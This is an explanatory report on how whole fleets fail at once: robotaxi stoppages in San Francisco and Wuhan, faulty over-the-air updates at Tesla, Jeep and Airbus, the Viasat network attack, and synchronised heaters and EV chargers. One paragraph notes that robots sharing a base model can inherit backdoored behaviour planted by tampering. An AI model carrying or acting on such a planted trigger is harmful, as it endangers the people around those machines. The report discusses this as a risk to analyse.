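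In a hypothetical city, ten delivery companies each use their own controller, which stops the company's whole fleet on one day in 1,000. A supplier offers all ten a controller that fails on only one day in 2,000. They all switch, because doing so halves each company's lost days. Over 2,000 days, the city now has one day when all ten companies are out of action, instead of about 20 days when a single company is.

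The city loses half as many company-days as before, so it is worse off only if losing all ten companies at once is more than 20 times as bad as losing one. That is almost certainly not the case for takeaway meals, but it might be for medicines, since customers can switch companies when one fails but not when all ten do. None of the ten has much reason to consider this, because each compares only its own lost days. The case against monoculture therefore depends on how much better the shared model is (a controller that failed one day in 20,000 would be hard to refuse) and on how steeply harm rises with the number of simultaneous failures.

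The example also assumes that the ten original controllers fail independently. If they all came from the same base model, the city already had part of the monoculture's risk without the benefit of the better controller.

### From language models to machines

Language models are much easier to compare than robots because a researcher can put the same thousand questions to dozens of them in an afternoon. But the results apply only partly to cars and warehouse robots.

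Physical devices are less likely to fail simultaneously than models in a test, because every model in a test gets every question, while a real-world trigger occurs at a particular place and time, when most of the fleet is somewhere else. Even when the cars had exactly the same weaknesses, they failed on the freeways in bursts of three to seven.

Machines can also recover from a mistake, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow. A car that has entered a closed lane, for example, can slow down or call for remote help, both of which were part of Waymo's June remedy. But a machine's mistakes can build on each other, because each action changes what its sensors pick up next. A car that passes the first cone is then in a lane with cones on both sides, a scene that may be rare in its training data.

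The training data probably overlap less, too. Robotaxi companies depend heavily on recordings made by their own cars, with their own sensors, in their own cities. But their data may have the same gaps. Floods, rolling police roadblocks and city-wide power cuts are rare everywhere, so every company has few examples of them. These events are also the most likely to affect many cars at once. Two companies' cars could therefore make quite different mistakes in everyday driving and still both do badly in the same storm.

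Developers of robots that follow spoken or written instructions often start from a model already trained on images and text from the web. If several manufacturers adapt the same base model, their robots can inherit the same weaknesses. These include accidental blind spots, vulnerability to the same misleading inputs, and behaviour that somebody planted by tampering with the base model. The robots won't always share these weaknesses, because further training can reduce or remove them, and differences in bodies and sensors change the inputs the model receives. A manufacturer that tests only its own finished robot may never learn which faults came from the base model or which other manufacturers' robots have them.

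## Why did robotaxi fleets stop all at once in San Francisco and Wuhan?

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent more requests for human help during a power cut than its staff could handle, and the cars waiting for answers blocked streets. In Wuhan, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in a single evening. They probably lost contact with Baidu's servers, but neither the company nor the city appears to have published a cause.

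### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a Waymo blog post from the following week, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

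Sometimes, though, the software can't determine whether it is safe to go, and it sends a confirmation request to a remote assistant. The assistant answers but doesn't steer, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. Its figure of 7,000 doesn't separate the crossings that needed confirmation from those that didn't.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars detected dark traffic signals from noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. By its account, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume at about 5 pm, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day. But Mary Ellen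 Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken stops for cars. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to go and move the car.

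Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of those signals without a long stop. But SFCTA reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road.

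### How the backlog forms

No robotaxi company says how often its cars need help. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) records that all seven American companies it asked refused to answer. The numbers in the following example are therefore illustrative. The number of operators a fleet needs to keep up with its requests is

operators = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

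Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every ten hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, which about two operators can handle. A third would be worth having because requests arrive in bunches. By the standard queueing formula, adding one would cut the average wait from a little over two minutes to about 13 seconds. If a power cut makes each car request help every 15 minutes, the fleet sends 4,000 requests an hour and needs about 67 operators to keep up.

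During the power cut, half the fleet of a company with ten operators would be standing still within about 13 minutes, even though ten is five times as many as it needs on an ordinary day. The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. Ten operators answer ten requests a minute, which is as many as 150 moving cars send, so the fleet settles with 150 cars moving and 850 stopped.

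| Operators on duty | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 970 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 150 | 850 | 85 minutes |
| 30 | 450 | 550 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 750 | 250 | 5 minutes |
| 67 | about 930 | about 70 | just over 1 minute |

In this example, the cars follow their rule and the operators work at their normal speed, so nothing is broken. But the rule depends on cars needing help at different times.

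Waymo's staffing is higher than two operators per 1,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, as of February 2026, or about 23 per 1,000. Some of them do other work, such as dealing with the emergency services after a collision. If all 829 cars had been out at once and asked for help at the rate in the example, they would have kept about 55 assistants busy, leaving few for every other city. The real rate may have been much lower or higher. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of assistants to cars or say when it would have more assistants.

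### A failure of management or of software?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, thought the cars' own software had not failed. Fortune quotes him calling the stoppage an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

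Waymo's account mostly supports him. The company took about 55 minutes to suspend the service after requests surged, which would have been far too late in the illustrative fleet. Waymo also had an earlier sign that the power cut was serious, since it had begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

Waymo told the hearing that it did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get passengers safely to their destinations, and that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return. Suspending service earlier would also have sent cars through dark intersections on their way to the depot. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers in mid-afternoon, which would have left fewer cars on the road when the requests surged.

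Koopman's distinction between management and software is less clear than it sounds. The rule that a car must wait for confirmation is part of the software, and the queue formed because hundreds of cars applied it on the same evening. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, a later article by Koopman (2026), comes close to this point when it argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination.

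The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Smith, a legal scholar, observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of a jam can't move even if its request is answered first, so the company has to treat the cars as one system to clear the jam efficiently. Smith suspects that companies in this industry are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

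### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

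This is a better remedy than hiring, because it removes the requests and works for a fleet of any size. It also removes a human check from every car in the region at the same moment, so the software has to handle dark intersections correctly on its own. That may still be worthwhile, since remote assistants also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

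The cars also have to receive the blackout marking, and power cuts can disable mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this outage did disable them, and several experts at first suspected that lost phone service had stopped the cars. A day or so later, Waymo attributed the stops to the backlog.

The remedy covers only dark traffic signals. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could leave debris on the roads, bring crowds into the streets and damage the phone network. Cars would then request help for many reasons, and no single message could answer them all. He suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Missy Cummings,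 a former safety adviser at NHTSA, was less willing to see the event as unusual. "California loses power all the time," she told Axios. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she argues that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. Witnesses and passengers cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said some were in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

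The police said the next day that numerous cars had stopped in the road and could not move, that passengers had got out safely, and that nobody was hurt. They gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and said the investigation was continuing. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet. The share of Apollo Go cars that stopped cannot be calculated without the number in service that evening.

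Passengers said customer support also failed. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated part of a ring road. His journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours, and customer service didn't answer his repeated calls. Another passenger said the car's emergency button kept cutting him off and that it took more than 20 calls to reach an agent, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The car doors opened, but traffic passing on both sides kept Lu and others inside, so passengers on the expressways were effectively trapped. A passenger elsewhere got out and walked away after about ten minutes.

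The evidence for collisions is weaker. Wang mentions online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July press account, refers to several such collisions but gives no source.

### Did the cars lose their connection?

That July account also states as fact, again without a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a safety strategy of stopping in place. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred something similar. He told Wang that when many cars stop at once, a breakdown in communication with the company's servers is more likely than a failure of the driving software.

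His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a bad update or a mistaken command could also stop many cars at once. Outside experts had also blamed a lost connection in San Francisco, but Waymo gave a different explanation. The evidence for a lost connection is stronger in Wuhan. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue", and a customer service agent told another passenger the same. Lu also said his car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded. It could evidently still drive, which fits a car that was waiting for contact better than one whose driving software had crashed. Passengers could phone Baidu and the police, so a general failure of the city's mobile network seems unlikely. If the connection did fail, the fault was probably on Baidu's side.

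On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it had begun an investigation and would make the findings public. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. No official finding appears to have followed. The lost connection remains the most likely explanation, but nobody in a position to know has publicly confirmed it.

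### Four months off the road

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the day after the stoppage. In late April, Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the authorities had stopped issuing new licences for level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves under set conditions without a person ready to take over. The regulator treated the failure as a warning about the whole industry, so the pause also covered Baidu's main Chinese competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars used different software and had not stopped. *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) explains that the pause prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. Cars that already had permits could keep running.

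The pause lasted about three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that it had ended. Apollo Go had also paused in several other cities, and *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reported that it was running again in some of them by late June, including Shenzhen and Chongqing. Service returned later in Wuhan, where passengers could again order cars in early August in three outer districts with simpler, quieter roads. FintecDaily describes users in one of these districts who waited a long time without getting a car.

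On 18 August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice that users accept when they order a ride. It now lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks. The change may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but it doesn't help other drivers who get stuck behind a stopped robotaxi.

### When is it safe to stop?

More remote assistants would have helped in San Francisco, where, by Waymo's account, the cars could connect but had to wait in a queue. More assistants would have done little in Wuhan if the cars there could not reach them. In that case, the cars would have needed to get out of traffic without help. A draft Chinese standard would require this ability, and companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over when they lose contact. Zhu thinks the cars in Wuhan should have done so.

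Engineers have good reasons to make stopping the default. A car that doesn't understand what is in front of it does less damage at rest than at 50 km/h, and a single car stopped on a city street usually causes only a short delay for the people behind. An engineer who considers one car at a time will therefore choose stopping in nearly every case. Siemens reasoned the same way about the lock-out on its trains.

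Even a single car stopped in the fast lane of an elevated road at night is a hazard to its passengers and everyone behind it. When a self-driving car can't continue, it should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't deserve to be called level 4. By this test, stopping in the road was a poor fallback for each car in Wuhan, and it was worse because 100 cars did it.

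A two-minute wait at a dark intersection in San Francisco was a good choice for one car, but it became harmful when several cars did it together. One resident counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment, and his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. First responders had to move at least two of the stopped cars when they were needed elsewhere.

The event that stopped the cars had also created an emergency. A single car's breakdown is unrelated to whether an ambulance needs that street in the next ten minutes, but power cuts, floods and earthquakes stop many cars and send out many ambulances in the same hour. A delay that would be harmless on an average day is then much more likely to hurt somebody.

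Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but several hundred cars may need kerb space in the same few streets, and an elevated road may have nowhere to pull over. A car that has only lost its connection still has working cameras and brakes, so it could drive slowly to the next exit. A car with faulty perception software should not try this, since it might hit somebody. The best fallback therefore depends on what has failed, which the car has to determine without outside help.

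## What happens when one bad update or command reaches every device?

In the best-documented accidents, a bad update gave thousands of vehicles the same fault but did little known harm. The fault affected only some of the vehicles at first, and the manufacturers could usually correct it within days. An attacker's command leaves less time to react, because the attacker can make the devices fail at the same time and may also stop the repair from reaching them.

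### From developer to device

An update begins when developers change the code or train a new model. A set of programs called a build system packs the result into one file. Testers try it on a few devices, then the company digitally signs the file and puts it on a server. Each device contacts the server from time to time, downloads the file, checks the signature, installs the new version, usually restarts, and reports which version it is running. Because all the devices download the same file, a mistake made at any step before the download ends up in every device that installs it.

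Unlike a software update, a command or changed setting doesn't have to be installed. The company's server sends an instruction to switch off, draw less power or stop using some feature, and the device carries it out within seconds. Companies tend to test changed settings less thoroughly than new software, although a bad setting can do as much damage.

A digital signature uses a pair of very large numbers called keys. The company keeps the private key secret and builds the public key into every device at the factory. To sign a file, the company computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anybody alters the file, and then combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. The device computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The method is designed so that nobody can make a valid signature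 without the private key, even if they have the public key.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact file. It protects the device from a stranger who sends a fake update or alters a real one on the way. But it doesn't show that the software works, because a company signs faulty updates with the same key as working ones. It also doesn't show that the company meant to send the file. If an intruder has stolen the key, or changed the code before the company signed it, the signature will still be valid and every device will accept it. A company can require several people to approve each release with separate keys, so that one stolen key isn't enough to release an update, but they may all miss the same bug.

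### Tesla's false braking

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to customers testing an early version of Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) explains that when a car woke from a standby mode that puts one of two chips to sleep, the chips could lose contact with each other. The neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep then ran irregularly, and the car could misjudge the velocity of vehicles around it. It could then give a false collision warning or brake hard for no reason, risking a collision with the vehicle behind.

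Tesla blamed the connection between the chips rather than the neural networks, so a test of the AI model alone would probably have missed the fault.

Customers began reporting the fault on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Its engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, though some cars had gone without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived.

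The customers who received this release had signed up to try unfinished software, so they were probably quicker than most to notice and report a problem.

### Jeep's loss of power

Jeep's manufacturer took longer to respond to a fault that was arguably more dangerous. On 10 October 2025, some owners of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an infotainment update, and some of the vehicles then stalled and stranded their drivers, according to WardsAuto. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) attributes this to incomplete communication between the module that links the vehicle to outside networks and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could reset while the vehicle was moving, cutting power without warning. The vehicle's systems exchange messages, so a change to one can disable another.

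The company received the first complaints on Friday, 10 October, and opened an investigation the following Tuesday. That same day, NHTSA called to say it had received more than 200 complaints and had noticed owners discussing the problem online. Canada's regulator had seven more complaints, and the company had 235 customer and service records that might relate to the fault.

The recall covered 24,238 vehicles in the United States, and GuideAutoWeb lists another 1,707 in Canada. The company estimated that all the American vehicles had the defect, but it didn't count how many had lost power. There was about one complaint or record for every 60 recalled vehicles, and several may concern the same vehicle.

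FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries as of 15 October. By 17 October, when it filed its report, it had prevented further losses of power by changing a server policy, but it was still working on a permanent remedy.

The lack of known crashes in both cases is only weak evidence that such faults are harmless. Both companies filed their reports about a week after the fault appeared, so the reports would not include crashes discovered later. Both fleets also had drivers at the wheel who could steer a stalled Jeep to the side of the road, whereas a robotaxi would have to do that by itself.

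### The Airbus reversal

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident investigators. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the American investigators' preliminary findings, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries.

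AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue identified a faulty elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll, and replaced it. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The weakness was in computers running software version L104, and about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service, potentially had it. According to *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, in the worst case the elevators could move on their own and put more stress on the aircraft than its structure can bear.

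Airbus issued its alert 29 days after the incident, taking much longer than Tesla or Jeep, but it had very little evidence. Hundreds of Jeep owners complained within days, while Airbus and the regulators cite only one flight. In July 2026, EASA still described the computer's malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" in that incident.

The suspected trigger also affects how many devices fail at once. A Tesla wakes from standby when its owner uses it, so the false braking would have been scattered across the day. A burst of solar radiation can reach many aircraft at once, but each computer would presumably still have only a small chance of an error. A severe solar storm would therefore be more likely to disrupt a few flights in one afternoon than thousands.

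Regulators ordered airlines to make the change before each aircraft's next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. For most aircraft, this meant going back to the previous software version, L103+. Oman Observer's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025) describes how engineers carried a device called a data loader into the cockpit and transferred the old version by cable, a method meant to prevent cyberattacks. At least one large airline didn't have enough loaders, and some older aircraft needed a new computer.

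Airbus also lacked a complete, current record of which aircraft had which software. Its first alert gave no serial numbers, and engineers spent about a day working out which aircraft needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, but only about 550 of them might need work, which would take three hours each. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025). JetBlue planned to cancel about 20 flights that day, and the Colombian airline Avianca had stopped taking bookings for dates before 8 December.

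### When the sender is compromised

On 24 February 2022, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other parts of Europe lost their connection to KA-SAT, a broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an intruder in the network's management system sent legitimate commands to many modems at once, leaving them unable to connect. Viasat found no sign that anybody had tampered with the modems' software or used the normal update process. The modems carried out the commands because they came from an authorized source. Stricter signature checks on updates would not have helped, because the intruder didn't send an update.

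Britain, the United States and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia that May, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

The customers included operators of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Enercon, the German company that makes and services the turbines, could no longer fully monitor or control them remotely, but it said in a statement published by Evwind that they were still generating power in automatic mode. This fallback is the main reason the attack had so little effect on the electricity supply. The case is weaker evidence of what a deliberate attack on turbines would do, because the intruder cut their communications without touching their controls. Enercon considered the turbines collateral damage, Modern Power Systems reports.

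### When the manufacturer disables the device

Manufacturers can also disable their customers' devices on purpose, and it may be hard to find out afterwards what they did. In late 2024, some Deye solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed an error message. Deye also supplies hardware and software for inverters sold by an American company, Sol-Ark. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* interprets a statement from Sol-Ark to mean that Deye had used the internet to shut down inverters sold outside Sol-Ark's network, and that only offline inverters would keep working.

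Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown a message after failing an automatic authorisation check. Deye's contracts forbid distributors to sell models there that lack American safety certification. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the owners replacements at a reduced price.

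The number of inverters is unknown, and the public evidence doesn't show whether Deye sent a command or the inverters applied a rule that Deye had written earlier. Requiring a valid signature would not have protected the owners in either case, because Deye was the legitimate source of the software. Deye can reach at least some of its products remotely. In a notice about security flaws in its microinverters, it told customers that its support team could install the corrected software that way.

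### Faults and malice compared

A fault usually needs a trigger, such as a car waking from standby, and each device meets the trigger at its own time. The first failures then act as a warning. While the chance of failure is small,

failures before the repair ≈ devices × chance of failure per device per day × days until the repair.

Suppose a million heaters install software with a bug that gives each heater a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping on any day. About 100 stop on the first day. If the manufacturer takes two days to notice and another day to send a fix, about 300 stop. Noticing in one day instead of two would prevent about 100 of those failures.

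An intruder who controls all million heaters doesn't depend on chance and can stop them all before the first customer complains. Faster detection wouldn't prevent any of these shutdowns, but it would let repairs start sooner. The intruder can also choose when to attack. The attack on Viasat's network began at almost the same time as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when losing communications mattered far more than usual.

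Some accidental faults can be as sudden as a deliberate attack. Software that mishandles a particular date, for example, can fail everywhere at midnight. So the timing of a mass failure doesn't prove that somebody intended it.

An attack is also harder to repair than a bug, because an intruder can react to what the engineers do. Engineers fixing a bug can usually trust the channel through which they send the correction, but an intruder may have disabled that channel, or may still control it and undo the repair. The company then has to secure its own systems first, and may have to shut down the channel that its devices need. If it mistakes the attack for a bug, it may lose time looking for an error in software that works correctly.

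But faults are probably much more common than attacks. Every release can introduce a mistake, while an attack requires someone with the skill to reach the controller and a reason to do it.

### When somebody has to visit the device

The channel that spreads a fault is also well suited to repairing it, because it already reaches every device and has permission to replace the software. The quickest repair is often to return to the previous version, whose behavior engineers already know. Some devices reject older versions because these may contain security flaws that intruders know about. For those devices, the company has to reissue the old code as a new release.

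| Fleet | How the repair reached it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 11,704 cars | Over the air | More than 99.8% corrected within six days of the faulty release |
| Jeep, about 26,000 vehicles | Change on the company's servers, with a permanent remedy to follow | Interim fix in place within a week of the first complaints |
| Airbus, about 6,000 aircraft | Cable in the cockpit, or a new computer | Fewer than 100 left three days after the alert |
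| Enercon, 5,800 turbines | New hardware at the turbine, or a mobile link | Just over half reconnected after 26 days, more than 95% after 54 |

The turbine figures come from Enercon's own statements, reported in Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* and Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. These repairs took weeks because the broken modems were the only link to many of the wind farms. A second link would have let Enercon reach the turbines while it replaced the modems. The company began preparing mobile connections for wind farms without a backup.

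Technicians also have to visit if a device can't start properly and so can't download a fix, as happened to many computers in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. They may also be needed if the hardware is faulty, or if an intruder has the private key and the matching public key is permanently built into the device. Sometimes a visit isn't necessary but is faster. A factory reset would have fully restored Viasat's modems, and some came back after an over-the-air update, but Viasat judged it quickest to replace many of the others and had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March.

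Airlines completed their repairs in days because airliners regularly land at airports with mechanics, and regulators can ground them. At three hours each, 6,000 aircraft need 18,000 hours of work, spread over hundreds of airlines. Repairing a million household inverters at three hours each would take three million hours, or about 1,800 technicians working for a year, not counting travel. The technicians would also need the owners to be home, which nobody can enforce.

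Airbus's cable is therefore a reasonable precaution for aircraft but a poor model for household devices. It prevents an intruder on the internet from sending software to the whole fleet, but it also means someone has to visit each machine to install every correction, and most household devices would never get that visit.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) faced the same trade-off in July 2026, when it added foreign-made inverters and mobile robots to its list of products that threaten national security. Blocking their updates would have closed one route for a hostile command but left known security flaws in devices that people already owned. The FCC allowed inverters and robots already authorised for use in the US to keep receiving updates that protect consumers, including security patches, until at least 1 January 2029.

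## Can devices synchronise without a fault or an attacker?

Yes, working devices will switch together if they all respond to the same clock, price or grid disturbance. This has happened with thermostats in simulations and with electric cars in a field trial. In both California and Virginia, many devices with the same protective settings have disconnected at once, removing more than 1,000 MW of supply or demand each time. Germany had to modify about 200,000 solar installations to avoid a larger disconnection.

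### A million heaters

Suppose a million homes each have a 3-kilowatt (kW) electric heater, which a thermostat turns on and off so that it runs 40% of the time. Each heater draws either 3 kW or nothing, but on average 400,000 of them are on, and together they draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW), or 1,200 MW. If they switch independently, the standard deviation of the number running is

√(1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 490 heaters,

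or about 1.5 MW. The total therefore stays within a few megawatts of 1,200, and the grid operator can forecast it from the weather without knowing anything about a particular heater.

Now suppose an aggregator switches all the heaters off for an hour during the evening peak. This is a form of demand response, which means changing when devices use electricity in response to a price or a signal. By the end of the hour, nearly every home has cooled enough that its thermostat would turn the heater on. When the aggregator returns control to the thermostats, nearly all the heaters start together and draw almost 3 GW.

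The homes also have to recover the heat they missed. The heaters would have used 1.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) during the hour. Running continuously, they use 1.8 GW more than they need to keep the homes warm, so catching up takes 1.2 ÷ 1.8 hours, or 40 minutes. In practice it takes slightly less, because a cool house loses heat more slowly. Many thermostats then switch off at about the same time, and demand falls below its usual level.

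The aggregator could instead make each heater wait a random time before it restarts. The table is based on waiting times spread evenly between zero and the longest delay.

| Longest delay | Fastest rise in load | Highest load | Heating postponed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 GW at once | 3 GW | 1.2 GWh |
| 10 minutes | 300 MW a minute | 3 GW | 1.3 GWh |
| 30 minutes | 100 MW a minute | 3 GW | 1.5 GWh |
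| 2 hours | 25 MW a minute | 2.3 GW | 2.4 GWh |

A ten-minute delay turns the jump into a ramp, which gives power stations time to respond, but it doesn't lower the peak because the last heater starts long before the first has caught up. Only a delay of more than 40 minutes lowers the peak, and with a two-hour delay some homes go without heating for three hours. The delays also add to the postponed demand, because the longer a heater stays off, the more heating it has to make up.

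### Thermostats that stay in step

The heaters can stay synchronised for some time after they have caught up. In the usual model of a thermostat, which *Frequency regulation with thermostatically controlled loads* (2020) describes for cooling appliances, the device switches on at one temperature limit and off at another, and does not change in between. Two similar homes whose heaters start together will therefore reach the upper limit together, cool together and start together again. The heaters gradually stop switching together only because homes differ, for example in how well their walls hold heat.

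*Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) reports that when cooling appliances are switched off for ten minutes, their demand then rebounds in a spike about as large as the original reduction, and keeps rising and falling for several cycles. The swings can be comparable to the total power that the appliances normally draw. According to the paper, a control scheme that ignores these swings may do more harm than the fluctuations it was meant to remove.

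An aggregator can cause the same trouble without switching anything off, by changing every thermostat's setting at once. Soumya Kundu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, and a co-author write in *Safe Protocol for Controlling Power Consumption by a Heterogeneous Population of Loads* (2012) that standard control methods perform well for shifts below 0.1 °C. Larger shifts cause swings that a central signal can't easily cancel, because the appliances differ in ways the controller has no data on.

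The remedy may be easier to apply on the device. In *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) designed an algorithm that each appliance runs without a central manager or any contact with other appliances. They proved that it desynchronises identical appliances, and in simulations it also reduced swings in power use across a mixed population.

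There is less field evidence. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) reports a small pilot with heat pumps and electric water heaters. On winter days, controlling the devices directly gave peaks 2 to 5 kW lower on average than ripple control, an older method in which the utility switches groups of devices together by sending a signal along the power lines. But the peaks were no lower than without any control, which suggests that ripple control had been raising the winter peaks.

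### Prices and clocks

A shared price can synchronise devices that have no controller in common. If electricity becomes cheap at half past midnight, a charger that minimises its owner's bill will start then. So will a rival company's charger with different software, because both are correctly minimising the bill.

More accurate clocks make the jump in load sharper. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for Britain's grid operator, notes that smart chargers usually set their clocks over the internet and are typically less than a second out. Clocks that people set by hand can differ by several minutes, and those differences used to spread the load by accident.

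Electric cars charging at the same time have already changed when some British homes use the most power. Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* describes smart-meter data from trial homes run by the Energy Systems Catapult, a British research centre. Where about half the homes have an electric car, demand peaks in the middle of the night at twice the early evening peak. Where every home has one, the night peak is about four times the early evening peak, with a notable spike at 00:30. Most owners charge at home only two or three times a week, so the night peak could be higher before a holiday weekend, when more of them want a full battery.

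*Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs* (Samende et al., 2025) found the same effect in a field trial with fewer electric vehicles. When 20% to 30% of vehicles were electric and each scheduled its own charging around the tariff, their combined demand exceeded the traditional evening peak. A national grid has spare capacity at night, so the first problem is likely to be an overloaded local cable or transformer.

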